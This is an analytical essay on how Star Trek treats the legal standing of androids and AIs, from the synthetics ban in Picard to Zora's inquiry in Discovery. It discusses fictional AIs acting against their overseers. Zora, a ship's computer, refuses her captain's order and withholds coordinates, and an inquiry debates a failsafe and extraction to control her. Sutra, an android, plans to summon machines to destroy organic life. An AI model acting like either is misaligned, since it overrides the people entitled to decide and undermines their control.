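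Bennett argues mainly from his beliefs about the Federation's character, though he admits that the ban reflected badly on it. Rosen stays closer to what the characters say, particularly the order to disassemble active units. But her reading is hard to reconcile with Index, who is working in a Starfleet building fourteen years later and would have been switched off if the ban had condemned every artificial being.

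Both could be right about the people they have in mind. As far as the series shows, no android in the Federation was an active citizen in 2385. Data was dead, B-4 may already have been in pieces, and the A500s had no recognized rights to lose. The Federation could therefore believe it was banning a technology without harming any citizen. A government that believed this had little reason to write protections into the law for androids who were persons. No character mentions any, and their absence mattered only once such androids appeared.

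### Dahj and Soji

Dahj Asha, the young woman with the Daystrom fellowships, is an android and doesn't know it. Bruce Maddox, who left the Federation after the ban, made her and her twin, Soji. Jurati says his method, fractal neuronic cloning, is a way to reconstruct Data's code, and perhaps his memories, from a single positronic neuron, and that it produces androids in pairs. The twins are flesh and blood and remember a childhood they never had. According to TV Tropes, Soji is 37 months old when she learns she is an android, so Maddox made her around 2396, about eleven years into the ban.

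Maddox broke the law if it applied where he was working. Federation law would normally stop at the Federation's borders, which he had crossed, but the treaty, if there was one, might have covered his new home. Either way, the twins had no part in the decision to create them, and a law that only forbade their creation would have left them as free as a cloned child would be.

The order about active units could still apply to Dahj, who lives in Boston. She has done nothing to break it, and she could comply only by ceasing to be an android. Real courts distrust laws of this kind. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the United States Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to be addicted to drugs, because it punished a condition rather than an act. On the wide reading, the Federation's ban would go further, since Dahj did not even know she was an android.

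Dahj understands the danger as soon as Picard tells her that she may be Data's daughter. Since the attack on Mars, people have thought of androids as killers, and she is horrified that she might be one of them. Picard comforts her by telling her that her memories are her own and that, if she is Data's daughter, she is dear to him. He doesn't mention her legal position, which would have given her little comfort. He suggests that they go together to the Daystrom Institute for help. That could have put her in danger if the order to disassemble active units still stood, since the institute's laboratory kept B-4 in a drawer.

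Romulan assassins kill Dahj before she and Picard can leave. Someone alters the security recordings so that Picard seems to have been alone, and her death never becomes a case that might have tested her legal status. Commodore Oh of the Zhat Vash complains in private that the team "destroyed the thing before it could be interrogated". Oh is speaking as a fanatic, not stating Federation law, but the ban makes it harder to show that the law would have treated Dahj as more than a thing.

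Soji is safer from the Federation than her sister was, because she works as an anthropologist on a captured Borg ship under Romulan control, but she is not safe from the Romulans. Narek, an agent on the ship, has become her lover to spy on her, and his superior on Earth, Lieutenant Rizzo, calls her "the machine" in a holographic call to him. Soji's job is to help people whom the Borg had absorbed and who have since regained their independence. Hugh, the project's director, tells her that others see these former Borg either as property to exploit or as hazards to lock up, and that they have no rights in either case. He means only his own people, but Federation law leaves Soji in almost the same position, as the product of an illegal technology and a danger to the public.

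### An empty laboratory and a dead son

The ban ended the careers of most people in Jurati's division. She recalls that Maddox had recruited her and that the ban crushed him before he disappeared. Louvois's ruling had once held up his work for Data's sake, but no one asked what an android wanted before the ban stopped it again.

Maddox continued his work despite the ban, far from colleagues who could check it. Admiral Haftel had at least wanted specialists to supervise Lal. The next androids of her kind grew up in secret, and Maddox sent the twins out into the galaxy with false memories and no warning that anyone might hunt them. Deceiving them was his choice, but the ban meant that no ethics committee or research council could object, and that the twins could not safely ask the Federation for help if they discovered the truth.

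"Nepenthe", the seventh episode of *Picard*, shows a cost that the law's supporters probably never imagined. Riker and Troi have settled on the planet Nepenthe with their daughter, Kestra. According to Reactor's review, they moved there for their son, Thad, who had a rare disease, because the soil has regenerative properties. Thad died of the disease.

According to DITL's *Mandaxic Neurosclerosis*, an entry in a fan reference work, a silicon-based virus causes the disease. Doctors could in theory cure it completely by culturing the patient's infected cells in an active positronic matrix, but by the time Thad fell ill, no active matrices were left and the ban prevented anyone from developing new ones.

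Thad's death is the clearest evidence that the ban applied to a technology as well as to beings. His doctors needed a working sample of the material that androids think with, and they were not trying to create a mind. A law aimed at that material alone could have licensed a hospital to keep a sample under guard, and this would have posed little risk to Mars or anywhere else. The series mentions no such exception and no attempt by Riker or Troi to obtain one.

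The cure might have been less simple if the only active matrix available had been a living android's brain. Doctors would have needed the android's permission, and Thad's claim to treatment would have conflicted with the right to refuse a procedure, which Data had won at his hearing. A matrix in a laboratory dish, with no mind in it, would have raised no such conflict, but the ban treated both the same way.

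Troi tells this story to Soji, whom Picard has brought to the house for shelter and who has only recently learned that she is artificial. Soji eats a tomato from the garden, the first she can remember tasting, and says that real things are always better. Troi answers that real isn't always better, and explains that a synthetic component could have saved her son.

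## The repeal of the ban and what followed

"Et in Arcadia Ego", the two-part finale of *Picard*'s first season, takes Soji to Coppelius, the planet where Maddox built her. By the end, the Federation has placed Coppelius under its protection and lifted the ban on synthetics. Viewers see a Starfleet captain announce the protection in front of a Romulan fleet, but learn of the repeal only in passing, after it has happened.

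### The settlement on Coppelius

After the ban, Maddox went to Coppelius with Altan Soong, the son of Data's maker, and according to Memory Alpha they created a new generation of androids there. Chabon took the planet's name from "The Sandman", an 1816 story by E. T. A. Hoffmann about making automata. Few of these androids could have lived unnoticed on Earth, as Dahj did. In *I noticed a little turbulence* (2020), a review of the first part, DeCandido describes them as golden-skinned and yellow-eyed, like Data.

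Commodore Oh is approaching with 218 Romulan ships to destroy the androids. Sutra, an android with Soji's face, thinks the Admonition offers a way to survive. The Romulans had taken it as a warning about synthetic life, but Sutra discovers that it is a message to synthetic minds. An alliance of machines from beyond the galaxy watches over artificial life and will come if called. Its help would mean the end of organic life, which Sutra is willing to accept.

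Picard asks the androids to escape with him on *La Sirena* and promises to persuade the Federation to lift the ban. Altan Soong reminds them that the Federation didn't listen to Picard before. Soong has a point, since Picard's resignation over the Romulan evacuation in 2385 achieved nothing, and no episode shows him pleading for the androids the Federation dismantled that year. Picard is also offering a political campaign to people who may have only hours to live. The androids lock him in Maddox's old room.

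Metawitches' recap argues that the androids would have done better to run and wait for the ban to end, since there were never many of them and they weren't banned everywhere. Running would have protected them better from the ban than from the Romulans, who had already killed Dahj on Earth and would presumably have kept hunting them. But even having nowhere to run would not excuse Sutra's plan to kill all organic beings for what some of them did. The ban also punished a whole group for the acts of some, and her plan would extend that reasoning to a whole galaxy.

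The plan disappointed some reviewers. Baker-Whitelaw complained that the series had built a nuanced allegory about the oppression of synthetics, then had Soji help build a beacon to summon machines that would kill everyone else. DeCandido disliked the discovery that the androids were evil, and Bennett replied in the comments that only Sutra was. Bennett was writing before the second part, in which Soji programs the beacon and other androids guard it, though they seem more frightened than evil.

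### Soji's decision

Soji visits Picard in his room and tells him that organics have always made the life-and-death decisions for synthetics. He answers that saying she has no choice is "a failure of imagination", as Trek Report quotes him, and begs her not to become the monster the Romulans fear.

By then Sutra has given the androids a new reason to be afraid. She secretly freed Narek, the Romulan spy, and with his help killed an android named Saga, then let the others believe that Narek had acted alone. Altan Soong learns the truth from Saga's recorded memories. He confronts Sutra beside the beacon and knocks her down with a device while they are talking. TV Tropes notes that viewers can't tell whether he has switched her off or killed her. Metawitches considers his attack no better than what Sutra did to Saga, and suggests that the androids haven't learned to respect others because their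 maker doesn't respect them.

Altan Soong had been much gentler with a human killer. Earlier in the season, Jurati murdered Maddox after Oh forced a vision of the Admonition into her mind. When Altan Soong learns of the murder, he says "Shame on you" and gives her work in his laboratory, which DeCandido finds outrageous. Bennett thinks Jurati was not to blame and suspects the Admonition warped Sutra in the same way. If he is right, the same excuse should apply to Sutra. Altan Soong could justify stopping Sutra by force, since she was about to summon the machines, but nobody asks afterwards what became of her.

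Soji doesn't know about the murder. She throws away the explosive that Picard's friends have smuggled in to destroy the beacon, and switches the beacon on. Picard, who is dying of a brain disease, has escaped with Jurati and is flying *La Sirena* against the Romulan fleet to gain time. He has told Soji that he is giving her his life in the hope of changing her mind.

When Starfleet ships arrive, Picard again asks Soji to shut the beacon down, and says that if this doesn't satisfy the Romulans, they will have to answer to the Federation. She asks whether he means the Federation that "banned us and threw us on the scrap heap". Picard replies that if the Federation wanted to destroy the androids, it would have joined the Romulans, and that he trusts her to make the right choice. This is a weak defence of the Federation, because declining to help with a massacre is the least anyone could expect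 of it. Picard's own conduct is more persuasive, because Soji can see that he has used the last of his strength to protect her. She smashes the controls as mechanical tentacles begin to emerge from a hole in the sky.

Siskoid (2020), in *Star Trek 1501 Et in Arcadia Ego Part 2*, defends the episode as a moral fable in which Picard gives Soji the choice she believes organics have withheld from her. The choice is real, and she makes it well, but she makes it while a Romulan fleet threatens to attack. Picard also asks her to use it to show the Romulans how wrong they are about her, though he never had to prove that he was harmless before anyone would defend him.

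### Protection while the ban stood

Riker has come out of retirement to command the Starfleet ships as an acting captain. TV Tropes reports that he invokes the Treaty of Algeron, an old agreement between the Federation and the Romulans, and declares that Ghulion IV, also called Coppelius, is a Federation protectorate under Starfleet's jurisdiction. Oh argues that her claim takes precedence because she arrived first. Riker answers by playing a request for help that Picard sent a day before she arrived.

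Riker and Oh argue about territory. The earlier claim would win, and the same argument would work for an uninhabited planet with useful minerals. Neither mentions any right of the androids to live there. Riker may have chosen the argument most likely to work on Oh, who would hardly have accepted one about the rights of beings she had come to exterminate. The series doesn't explain how a treaty between two powers lets one of them take charge of a third people.

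The androids have not asked for protection either. Picard requested it for them, and by the time Riker uses the message, they have imprisoned Picard and he has escaped. Protectorates have usually had a fairly low status. In the British Empire, for example, people in a protectorate did not become British subjects, although Britain controlled their defence and foreign relations. Coppelius gains a powerful defender, but nobody offers its inhabitants citizenship or a vote on Federation law.

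The ban was still Federation law. Under a broad reading, Riker had just brought a whole settlement of illegal beings under the jurisdiction of Starfleet, which had lost the A500s and accepted their destruction. Soji therefore had good reason to ask about the scrap heap. Riker had his own reason to want the ban repealed, because it had kept doctors from curing his son.

Den of Geek suggests that the Romulans leave once Riker has shown that the planet is under Federation protection. TV Tropes gives more weight to Soji, because Oh still seems ready to fight after hearing Riker's claim and orders a retreat only when the beacon goes dark. The order of events supports the second reading. Riker's fleet makes an attack riskier, but the Romulans lose their reason to attack only when Soji shuts down the beacon.

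### Why the ban fell

Nobody on screen reads out the repeal, says which body passed it or explains why. IMDb's synopsis says only that the Federation lifts the ban before Picard and Soji leave on *La Sirena*. A later recap on StarTrek.com calls it a Starfleet ban, although Starfleet doesn't make the Federation's laws. The treaty Jurati had mentioned doesn't come up.

The Federation probably repealed the ban because it learned that the Zhat Vash had hijacked the A500s on Mars. TV Tropes reports this discovery and the repeal in a single sentence. If so, the repeal corrects a mistake about what happened there in 2385. It does not by itself recognize any right of synthetics, and it leaves open whether the ban would have been justified if the official account had been true.

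If the A500s had attacked Mars on their own initiative, they would have had minds of some sort, and those who took part might have been guilty of murder. The Federation could have tried them, or at least kept them from doing more harm. But their guilt would not have justified banning synthetics who took no part, such as Soji, who did not exist in 2385. The Federation could have lifted the ban for the sake of innocent synthetics at any time, without learning anything new about Mars.

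The discovery that an enemy hijacked the androids on Mars gives the Federation a new reason to restrict models like the A500. Engineers can usually repair a fault in an operating system, but the enemy may try again, and Oh has escaped. The Federation could respond by licensing android labour or requiring better security for it. The risk would not justify forbidding Soji to exist, but these measures would be a reasonable response to the attack. As far as viewers can tell, though, the Federation lifted the ban without any conditions.

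The Federation's treatment of the Romulans shows how strange the ban was. The Federation now knows that Romulans organized the attack on Mars and that one of them, Oh, rose to head Starfleet Security, yet no one proposes to outlaw Romulans. Elnor, a young Romulan whom Picard regards almost as a son, leaves with him on *La Sirena*, and no one holds Elnor responsible for what Oh did.

The timing of the repeal is also surprising because it followed the events on Coppelius. Someone else had controlled the androids on Mars, but those on Coppelius acted for themselves and came within moments of destroying organic life. If the Federation had still believed that one group's crime justified banning all synthetics, it would have had a far stronger case after Coppelius than after Mars. It may have abandoned that belief, which would make the repeal a change of principle. Or it may have given synthetics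 credit for Soji's decision to stop, in which case their freedom still depended on the conduct of one android. The episode doesn't establish which explanation is right.

### Whether it came too easily

After fourteen years, the ban ends offscreen. Most critics of the finale complain about haste in general, but the repeal is a good example. Trekking with Dennis' *Et in Arcadia Ego* calls the finale "rushed" and argues that the slow pace of the earlier episodes left too much plot for the last two. Baker-Whitelaw also found the plot very rushed, though she admired Stewart's part in it.

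The finale left out legal consequences, among other things. According to TV Tropes, the makers have said that Narek went into Federation custody, but they cut this for time. They may also have thought they could omit a few lines about how the Federation reached its decision, since the episode had to fit in a space battle, Picard's death and his return. Chabon, who had described the Federation as buckling under pressure, also wrote its recovery. TrekCore's *Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 2* credits him with the script and a share of the story.

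The finale has defenders. TrekCore's reviewer calls it a "tour de force", and Den of Geek's review argues that *Picard*, like the best *Star Trek* series, emphasizes theme more than plot. Siskoid admits that the story takes shortcuts but accepts them because they serve its lesson, to lead by example. For instance, Sutra is defeated so easily because Soji has to be the one who decides.

This works for Soji, whose change of mind viewers can follow from her first talk with Picard until she breaks the controls. It works less well for the Federation, because a fable about leading by example needs to show the example. Siskoid remarks that by the end "everyone's made good, including the Federation", and the Federation does send ships, which is brave and generous. But it never admits on screen that it was wrong about androids who had nothing to do with Mars, and nobody apologizes to Soji.

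### Picard's synthetic body

Picard dies soon after the battle, and Altan Soong and Jurati transfer his mind into an artificial body that Soong had built for himself. Memory Alpha classes this body, called a golem, as a type of android. It is made of organic material, works almost exactly like the person it copies, and can age and die.

While his mind is between bodies, Picard meets a surviving copy of Data's consciousness inside a computer simulation. Data asks Picard to shut him down, because he thinks a life that can't end has no meaning, and Picard later does so. Altan Soong and Jurati overhear the conversation and conclude that Picard wouldn't want to be immortal either, so they give him roughly the lifespan he would have had without the disease. Picard jokes that another ten or twenty years would have been all right. The complaint is reasonable, since they had decided whether he would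 return, in what form and for how long, and he found out only afterwards.

Picard wakes in a synthetic body, which the ban had forbidden anyone to build, before the episode mentions the repeal. On the wide reading of the ban, he may have briefly been an active synthetic whom officials were supposed to disassemble, despite being one of the ban's best-known critics. The script treats this lightly. Siskoid recalls a line in which Picard says he is now as free to travel as Soji.

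After that, nobody questions whether Picard is a person. Starfleet calls on him again early in the second season, according to Memory Alpha's *The Star Gazer (episode)*, and he is still an admiral in the third. When his son, Jack Crusher, asks how he survived the disease, Picard says that he didn't. Jack remembers the synthetic body and asks whether there is another in his size. Starfleet does require genetic confirmation for a ceremony in 2401, but only to verify Picard's identity.

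Siskoid regards Picard's new synthetic body as the finale's real cheat, because it changes nothing about him and gives Stewart nothing new to play. Syfy takes the change more seriously and suggests that Picard's empathy now draws on having been both human and android. The lack of change also matters legally, because if Picard keeps his name, rank and freedom in a synthetic body, Starfleet can't consistently disqualify Soji for what she is made of.

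A sceptic could reply that Starfleet accepts Picard because he used to be human. His friends knew him before the transfer and recognize him after it, whereas Soji has no earlier human life. The second season unintentionally supports this view. In its alternative history, a xenophobic Earth rules by conquest, and according to BreezeWiki that world's Picard also has a golem body, which he received after an enemy fatally injured him. Even a state that despises outsiders evidently accepts an artificial body when one of its own heroes needs it.

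### The android at Daystrom Station

After the repeal, Altan Soong started another golem, in the form of an older Data. He wanted it to combine the androids of his father's line into one new and better person, but he died before finishing it. Memory Alpha reports that Starfleet took all his work and made the unfinished android the security system of Daystrom Station, a secret site where the Daystrom Institute keeps experimental weapons and other dangerous objects. Its designation, Daystrom Android M-5-10, recalls Richard Daystrom's M-5 computer, which had once endangered Starfleet's ships.

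Riker, Raffi and Worf, another of Picard's former officers, discover the android in "The Bounty", a 2023 episode of the third season. They have broken into the station to learn what a group of hostile shapeshifters stole from it. The security system sends a holographic crow over their heads and plays notes from "Pop Goes the Weasel". Riker remembers that Data dreamed of crows and was trying to whistle this tune when the two first met. He realizes that the system is trying to communicate with them and whistles the missing notes. The vault containing the android soon opens.

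The sources agree that Data and Lore, the hostile android whom Noonien Soong built before Data, are both active minds in the android that La Forge wakes. Lal's presence is less certain. StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the episode includes her among the androids whose parts Altan Soong combined, and *It's always life or death* (2023) explains that her mind came with everything Data had copied into B-4. This is plausible because Data had saved her memories when she died. But when La Forge wakes the android, only Data, Lore, B-4 and Altan Soong speak. StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the next episode counts B-4 and Altan Soong as only memory files and leaves Lal out, while Memory Alpha treats all three as memory data. The android probably contains some record of Lal, but nothing suggests that she is alive in it.

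The repeal allowed engineers to build synthetics again and Starfleet to put them to work. Two years later, Starfleet was using this android as equipment, though it would have been contraband under the ban. No one on screen asks whether the android had agreed to guard the station, or whether anyone examined it before connecting it. According to Memory Alpha, the system also included the disassembled parts of B-4, so the end of the ban had not led anyone to put him back together.

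Starfleet could argue that the android was a failed experiment with several minds in conflict, and that waking it might have been cruel or dangerous. Lore had certainly been dangerous before. This would justify keeping the android safely in storage until someone could help it, but not giving it a job. The job also made the neglect harder to excuse, because the system showed its operators every day that it could think by recognizing individual people and designing a separate response to each of them. Because the station was secret, outsiders were unlikely to notice and object.

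Riker's team treats the android better, but they rescue it partly because they need the station's records, which are stored inside it. Once it is aboard their ship, Picard asks La Forge whether they could free Data by erasing Lore. La Forge answers that the android is too complex and that they might lose Data instead. Neither asks whether Lore, who is plainly conscious and says he wants to survive, has any right not to be erased. They treat the question as a technical one at first, although Picard had once fought in court to keep an engineer from taking Data apart.

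When the shapeshifters capture the ship, the crew lowers the barrier between Data's mind and Lore's, hoping Data will win. Data lets Lore take his memories one by one, until Lore has absorbed so many that the two become a single person, with Data's character in control. If this were judged as self-defence, it would be easy to forgive, since Lore was trying to delete Data.

The android who emerges has emotions, uses contractions and makes jokes. He tells Picard that the Data who asked to die is resting peacefully, but that there is nowhere else in the universe he himself would rather be. He could not consent to this new life beforehand, but he is glad to have it. His friends give him a current Starfleet uniform and accept him as Data.

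A court might find that harder, because Louvois's ruling protects Lieutenant Commander Data, and this android, who at first says he *was* Data, has a different body and carries parts of Lore and B-4. He could argue that Picard kept his identity through a similar change. But Starfleet had taken possession of him along with the rest of a dead man's research, and no one on screen withdraws its claim to him.

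## Zora, a conscious ship's computer in the 32nd century

Zora is the computer of the starship *Discovery*. In "...But to Connect", an episode of *Star Trek: Discovery* from December 2021, Starfleet sends an official to decide whether she may stay in the ship she runs. The episode is set almost eight hundred years after the Federation lifted its ban on synthetics. Hardly anyone at the inquiry doubts that Zora is sentient, though that was the difficult question in Data's case. But she controls the air, the doors and the weapons, and she has just refused an order from her captain.

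### How the computer became Zora

Zora was not created deliberately. In 2257 the ship met an ancient life form called the Sphere and absorbed its archive of 100,000 years of data. Section 31, the Federation's secret intelligence service, had a threat-assessment system called Control, which Den of Geek describes as having "evolved into evil". With the archive, Control could have wiped out all life in the galaxy. The crew took the ship more than nine hundred years into the future to keep the data from Control.

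The computer showed signs of a mind soon after the ship arrived in the 32nd century. In "Forget Me Not" (2020), Saru, then in command, asks it how to help his exhausted crew. An image of the Sphere flashes across a display, and the computer's voice and manner change, as StarTrek.com's *Recap* notes. Saru comes to suspect that the Sphere's data wants to protect the ship and everyone aboard. When hijackers later try to delete the data, it escapes into the ship's repair robots, according to Memory Beta.

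By the fourth season the computer has named herself Zora. In the captions archived as the University of Auckland's *The Examples* (2022), she tells Captain Michael Burnham that she has recently begun to feel emotions. One episode later, in "Stormy Weather", fear nearly stops her from working. The ship is trapped in a damaged region of space, a crewman has died, and Zora blames herself and says she can't help. Burnham calms her, then has the crew stored in the transporter's memory while the ship flies out through lethal heat. Burnham stays on the bridge until she passes out, and Zora then brings everyone back. In the University of Auckland's captions for that episode, Zora also calls herself "a sentient organism living inside of a supercomputer".

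### A rule about ships' systems

About a week later, Dr. Kovich, a Federation official who specializes in artificial sentience, comes aboard and reminds Burnham that Starfleet prohibits "sentient AI being fully integrated into Starfleet systems", according to the captions preserved as the University of Auckland's *But to Connect* (2022). This rule is much narrower than the old ban on synthetics, because it restricts where a sentient machine may be without making the machine itself illegal. Gray Tal, who speaks up for Zora at the inquiry, lives in a synthetic body, and nobody questions his right to it.

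No character explains where the rule came from. Britt, in *Star Trek canon just radically changed one huge starship AI rule*, thinks the reason is almost certainly the M-5, Richard Daystrom's computer, which attacked Starfleet ships in the 23rd century. That is plausible, but Control or the uncrewed Texas-class ships that killed Starfleet personnel in 2381 would also explain it. The rule may well be later than all of these incidents. In 2401 Starfleet was using an android with several minds as the security system of Daystrom Station, so either the rule didn't exist yet or Starfleet ignored it there.

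The purpose of Starfleet's rule against integrating sentient AI into a ship's systems is clearer than its origin. An android who turns against the crew can do great harm, but they can lock him out of a room. They could not count on doing that to Zora, because she operates the doors.

### The coordinates she withheld

A gravitational anomaly five light-years across has destroyed the planet Kwejian and could strike another inhabited world at any time. Its unknown makers live somewhere outside the galaxy. While delegates from many worlds gather to choose between attacking the anomaly and approaching its makers peacefully, Zora works out where the makers are. She won't tell anyone, because the crew would probably go there and be in great danger. Burnham explains that this decision belongs to the captain and her superiors and orders Zora to reveal the location, but Zora apologizes and refuses.

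An exocomp had also refused an order, but it was saving itself, and its refusal only left a repair unfinished. Zora is trying to protect other people, who have accepted dangerous work and have not asked for her protection. Her silence also leaves everyone in the anomaly's path worse off. Someone could believe that Zora is fully a person, with every right Data had, and still think she was not entitled to withhold the coordinates.

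Burnham wants to handle the matter herself, since it's her ship. Kovich corrects her, saying "it's Starfleet's ship," and reminds her that she's needed at the assembly. The inquiry therefore goes ahead without Burnham, who had talked Zora through her fear a week earlier and trusted her with the crew's lives.

### Extraction or a failsafe

Paul Stamets, the officer in charge of the ship's experimental drive, is the only person at the inquiry who is openly afraid of Zora. He lived through the fight against Control. When his partner, Dr. Culber, points out that Control never had emotions, Stamets says that this makes Zora worse, because she might get angry and open an airlock, or get scared and fire torpedoes. TrekCore's review criticizes his colleagues for treating his fear as the result of trauma when the ship really could kill them all.

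At one point Stamets has Zora play loud music and pulls the others into a huddle so she can't hear them. Saru stops the music, and Kovich insists on full transparency. Zora hears everything and answers for herself throughout, which gives her a much better chance to make her case than Lal or the exocomps had. Haftel interviewed Lal once and disliked her answers.

Kovich tells Zora that if he finds she poses a risk, he has the authority to extract her consciousness from the ship and place it in another form of her choosing. The crew had been unable to remove the Sphere's data before leaving the 23rd century, but technology has advanced in the 930 years since. Extraction would leave her alive, but Zora says that the ship is her form and that she is as attached to it as the others are to theirs. So the proposal is closer to making an officer give up her body than to transferring Lal to Galor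 IV.

To avoid extraction, Zora offers a more drastic measure, a failsafe she has built that will erase her sentience if she behaves threateningly. Stamets examines it, finds that it would work and is partly reassured. Gray and Ensign Adira Tal object at once. Adira is the first human to join successfully with a Trill symbiont, a creature that normally lives inside a host of another species. Adira recalls that the Trill had wanted to kill them too, before learning to accept them.

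One of the officers then makes the best argument against the device, which is that anybody aboard could find a way to destroy the ship, yet Stamets trusts them. Stamets answers that he knows their values and that Starfleet can discipline an officer who breaks the rules. He says the failsafe gives the crew the same power over Zora, but someone replies that disciplining officers doesn't mean killing them. TrekCore's reviewer similarly points out that captains don't execute subordinates for refusing an order, and adds that it is odd to trust a failsafe built by the being it is supposed to kill.

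Burnham's history supports the officers who object. StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the episode describes how, years earlier, she defied her captain in an attempt to attack the Klingons. Starfleet punished her but eventually gave her another chance, and she now commands a starship. Zora has disobeyed once, but nobody proposes the same treatment for her until the end of the inquiry.

Riker had planned to remove the exocomps' ability to refuse. The failsafe would leave Zora able to refuse, but she would know that the people she refused could kill her. Zora proposes the failsafe herself, but only after Kovich has threatened to remove her from the ship, so her consent means less than it seems to.

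### The evidence for a new form of life

When the discussion turns to her programming, Zora says her primary function is to care for *Discovery*'s crew. No ship's computer comes with that function, and she says she gave it to herself. Kovich and the others look for evidence of this change in her systems and at first find nothing. Adira then remembers seeing a small area of code that matches no known syntax and assuming it was left over from the ship's original 23rd-century computer.

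Zora says this area is part of her but she didn't intentionally create it, and she gives the group full access. It contains images of the ship, the Sphere, the journey to the future and moments of affection among the crew. The group decides that this is her subconscious and that the images may be dreams. Stamets asks whether she could have picked images that would please them. He is told that she seems not to have known about the area, and that there would be other signs if she had made it on purpose. Artificial intelligences in this period don't dream unless programmed to.

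This is better evidence than Zora's description of herself, because the investigators had to find it, but it is still thin. In real life, TrekCore's reviewer would want more than a quick look at some code and "a private camera roll". Saru also suspected that the Sphere's data wanted to protect the crew well before Zora had a name, so she may have inherited the purpose she believes she chose. That wouldn't make her less of a mind, because people inherit much of what they care about, but it weakens her claim to have set her own function.

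Kovich rules that Zora is a new life form and that Starfleet's rule against integrated AI therefore doesn't apply to her. He gives no reasons, but Redshirts Always Die's *Star Trek Discovery S4E7* (2021) argues that she showed herself to be a new life form by making care of the crew her own purpose.

The Spool says this exemption "seems like a cheat", and I agree, at least as a reading of the rule. Zora was in breach of it because she is sentient. Data's friends had to argue that he might have a mind, whereas at this inquiry having a mind is the problem, and Kovich solves it by moving Zora into another category. Her access to the airlocks doesn't change. Britt offers a possible distinction, that no one constructed Zora and she arose naturally from the ship's logs and experiences. But that hardly makes her safer than a mind that engineers designed and tested.

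Britt also overstates the change by describing the old rule as reversed. Kovich leaves the rule in place and exempts only Zora, so the next ship's computer to become conscious will need its own evaluation.

### Trust in both directions

Stamets persuades Zora with an argument about trust. He admits that he finds it hard to trust her, but says that trust is a choice and that he can make it if she does too. Zora asks for a moment and reviews how the crew has behaved. She finds that its members have consistently acted with care for others, and admits that she hadn't considered this before. She then gives them the coordinates.

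Zora did not obey Burnham's order, but she agreed when she was asked and given reasons. Riker also got more from the exocomps by asking than he would have by force, since they replaced his plan with a better one. Zora also examined the people who were examining her and decided that they had passed.

Kovich has also been examining them. At the end, Stamets asks whether Kovich would have extracted Zora if Stamets had not changed his mind. Kovich says he would have recommended moving Stamets to another ship. The Spool takes this to mean that extraction was never a serious possibility, and finds it too neat. But Kovich's answer covers only what he would have done about Stamets, and nobody asks what would have happened if Zora had kept the coordinates to herself.

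### The terms of joining

Even after Zora gives up the coordinates, Stamets worries that she might put her feelings above an order again. He tells her that everyone else aboard has accepted a place in a chain of command and she has not. She says she would very much like to. Kovich then announces his finding, and Stamets proposes that she join Starfleet as a specialist. She would have to swear an oath to uphold its bylaws, and Burnham and Admiral Vance, Starfleet's commander, would have to agree. She would then be bound by the same rules as the rest of the crew. Zora accepts, and the others get rid of the failsafe, which she has built so that she can't dismantle it herself.

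The oath makes Zora subject to discipline, as Stamets had wanted. An officer who disobeys can face a reprimand or a court martial, and Zora would presumably be entitled to the same procedures instead of being erased. The episode doesn't establish how Starfleet would punish someone who can't leave the ship or stop running it.

Zora's recognition is arguably conditional. She gets security only after she has obeyed, promised to keep obeying and taken a job, and Starfleet asks nothing like this of the people it rescues. Starfleet could reply that every officer accepts the same terms, and that nobody should run a warship's weapons without accepting them. Kovich also declares her a life form before anyone offers her a post, which supports Starfleet's case. But she had already said that she wanted to be under command, and no one says whether she could have stayed in the ship if she had chosen to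 remain a civilian.

The comparison between Zora and other officers fails mainly because she can't leave Starfleet as easily as they can. Data resigned when Starfleet asked too much of him, and Louvois upheld his right to refuse. If Zora resigned, she would have to give up her body or take Starfleet's ship with her. Kovich's remark about who owns the ship still applies after she joins Starfleet, and the inquiry doesn't address it.

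In the series finale, "Life, Itself" (2024), Burnham, now an elderly admiral, tells Zora that they will travel to a point in deep space, where everyone else will leave and Zora will wait, probably beyond Burnham's lifetime. The mission is a Red Directive, Starfleet's most secret kind of order, so when Zora asks what she is waiting for, Burnham can offer only one word she has overheard, "craft". In "Calypso", a 2018 short film set much later, Zora has been alone for about a thousand years.

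Giant Freakin Robot's *Star Trek Discovery Finale Betrays Franchise Ideals In One Huge Way* objects that Zora gets neither a choice nor an explanation, and asks whether Picard would have treated Data this way. In Burnham's defence, officers follow secret orders, and she doesn't know the reason for this one either. StarTrek.com's *Recap* of the finale says that Zora has mixed feelings but tells Burnham she is ready. Still, Starfleet could not order a human officer to spend a thousand years alone, so rules written for people with ordinary lifespans protect Zora poorly, even when Starfleet applies them to her equally.

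The writers had a practical reason for the scene. CinemaBlend's *Why Star Trek* reports that the showrunner, Michelle Paradise, had meant to deal with "Calypso" in a sixth season, but that the series' cancellation left only the finale for it. With a few more lines, Burnham could have asked Zora whether she was willing to go.

### Holographic cadets

*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy* (2026), set in the same era, has a hologram named Sam, short for Series Acclimation Mil, among its main characters. She comes from Kasq, which Telltale TV's *What to Expect from Star Trek* (2026) describes as a colony of photonic life forms, or beings made of light, and she is the first of them to attend the Academy. In the fifth episode, according to The Geek Twins (2026), she says that she was created 217 days earlier and that there is only one of her among the Federation's 37 trillion individuals. She seems to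 assume that she counts as one of those individuals.

Sam is only a few months older than Lal was when Haftel came for her, but Starfleet treats her as a student rather than a child who needs a guardian. Kerrice Brooks, who plays Sam, explained at a convention panel reported by Popverse that the character is "programmed to feel a certain age", although she is really like a newborn. Similar programming could have helped Data with Lal, who never fitted any human age. The rule that had threatened Zora might not apply to Sam, since she attends classes and doesn't run a ship.

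Sam is also an emissary. Her makers distrust organic beings and sent her to find out what they are like. Pop Heist reports that they instruct her to step up her studies, so she answers to them as well as to the Academy. This limits her freedom, but it probably protects her too. An engineer who wanted to take her apart would have to consider how Kasq might react, whereas Lal had only her father and his captain to object on her behalf.

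Her place at the Academy doesn't show what rights other holograms have, because Starfleet can admit one cadet, as it once admitted Data, without deciding anything about others like her. The holographic Doctor from *Voyager* is also at the Academy, and KQED gives his age as 900. Centuries earlier, the arbitrator in his case called him an artist but declined to call him a person.

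## How legal standing was won and lost across the cases

The table compares the main decisions about artificial beings. The episodes seldom show who could have overturned those decisions, so the last column is based mostly on the powers that courts, commanders and governments usually have.

| Case | Who decided | Instrument | Question | Result | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data's hearing, 2365 | Phillipa Louvois, a Starfleet legal officer | A ruling after a hearing | Whether Data could refuse disassembly | Data could refuse | A higher court, or the Federation by law |
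| The claim on Lal, 2366 | Nobody, in the end | Haftel's order, which Picard countermanded | Whether Starfleet could take her from Data | No decision before she died | Starfleet Command could have backed either man |
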